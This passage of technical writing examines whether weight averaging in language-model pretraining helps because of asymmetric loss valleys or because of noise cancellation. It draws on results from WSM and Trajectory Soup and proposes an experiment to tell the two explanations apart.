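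The argument from a shifted population loss applies much less to language models, because their training usually passes through most of the data only once. With fresh data, SGD minimises the population loss directly, so moving up the flat side of the valley can only raise that loss. *Anytime Pretraining* repeated no data, and averaging still worked about as well as learning-rate decay, so the benefit of averaging there cannot have come from moving up the flat side.

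One result from WSM does resemble the asymmetric prediction. Tian and colleagues continued training their model on 400 billion tokens of higher-quality text, either lowering the learning rate or keeping it constant and averaging the weights. The averaged model had a higher language-modelling loss (0.697 vs 0.675) but also a higher average benchmark score (63.95 vs 62.67). They interpret this as better generalisation.

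Benchmarks differ from the training text, so a displacement could in principle help on them even if no training example repeats. But the advantage was smaller when the data stayed the same, which suggests that it came from the change of data rather than the shape of the valley. Averaging also mixes in checkpoints that had seen less of the new text, which could raise the language-modelling loss without any asymmetry.

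Averaging several runs could help isolate a displacement. *Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) started several runs from one checkpoint and varied settings such as the data order and learning rate. It averaged checkpoints within each run and found that mixing the averages of two runs lowered the validation loss further. In the paper's quadratic analysis, averaging within a run removes that run's fluctuations, averaging across runs removes the differences between them, and an offset shared by all the runs remains.

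Asymmetry would produce such an offset because every run would spend more time on the same flat side. Lag would also produce one, but researchers could reduce it by shortening the averaging window. If an offset remained and grew with the learning rate, they could plot the loss along it to see whether it led up a flat side. They could then remove most of the offset with the two-learning-rate correction by Dieuleveut and colleagues. If the corrected network had a lower training loss but did worse on new data, the offset would have helped the network generalise, and noise cancellation could not fully explain why averaging works.
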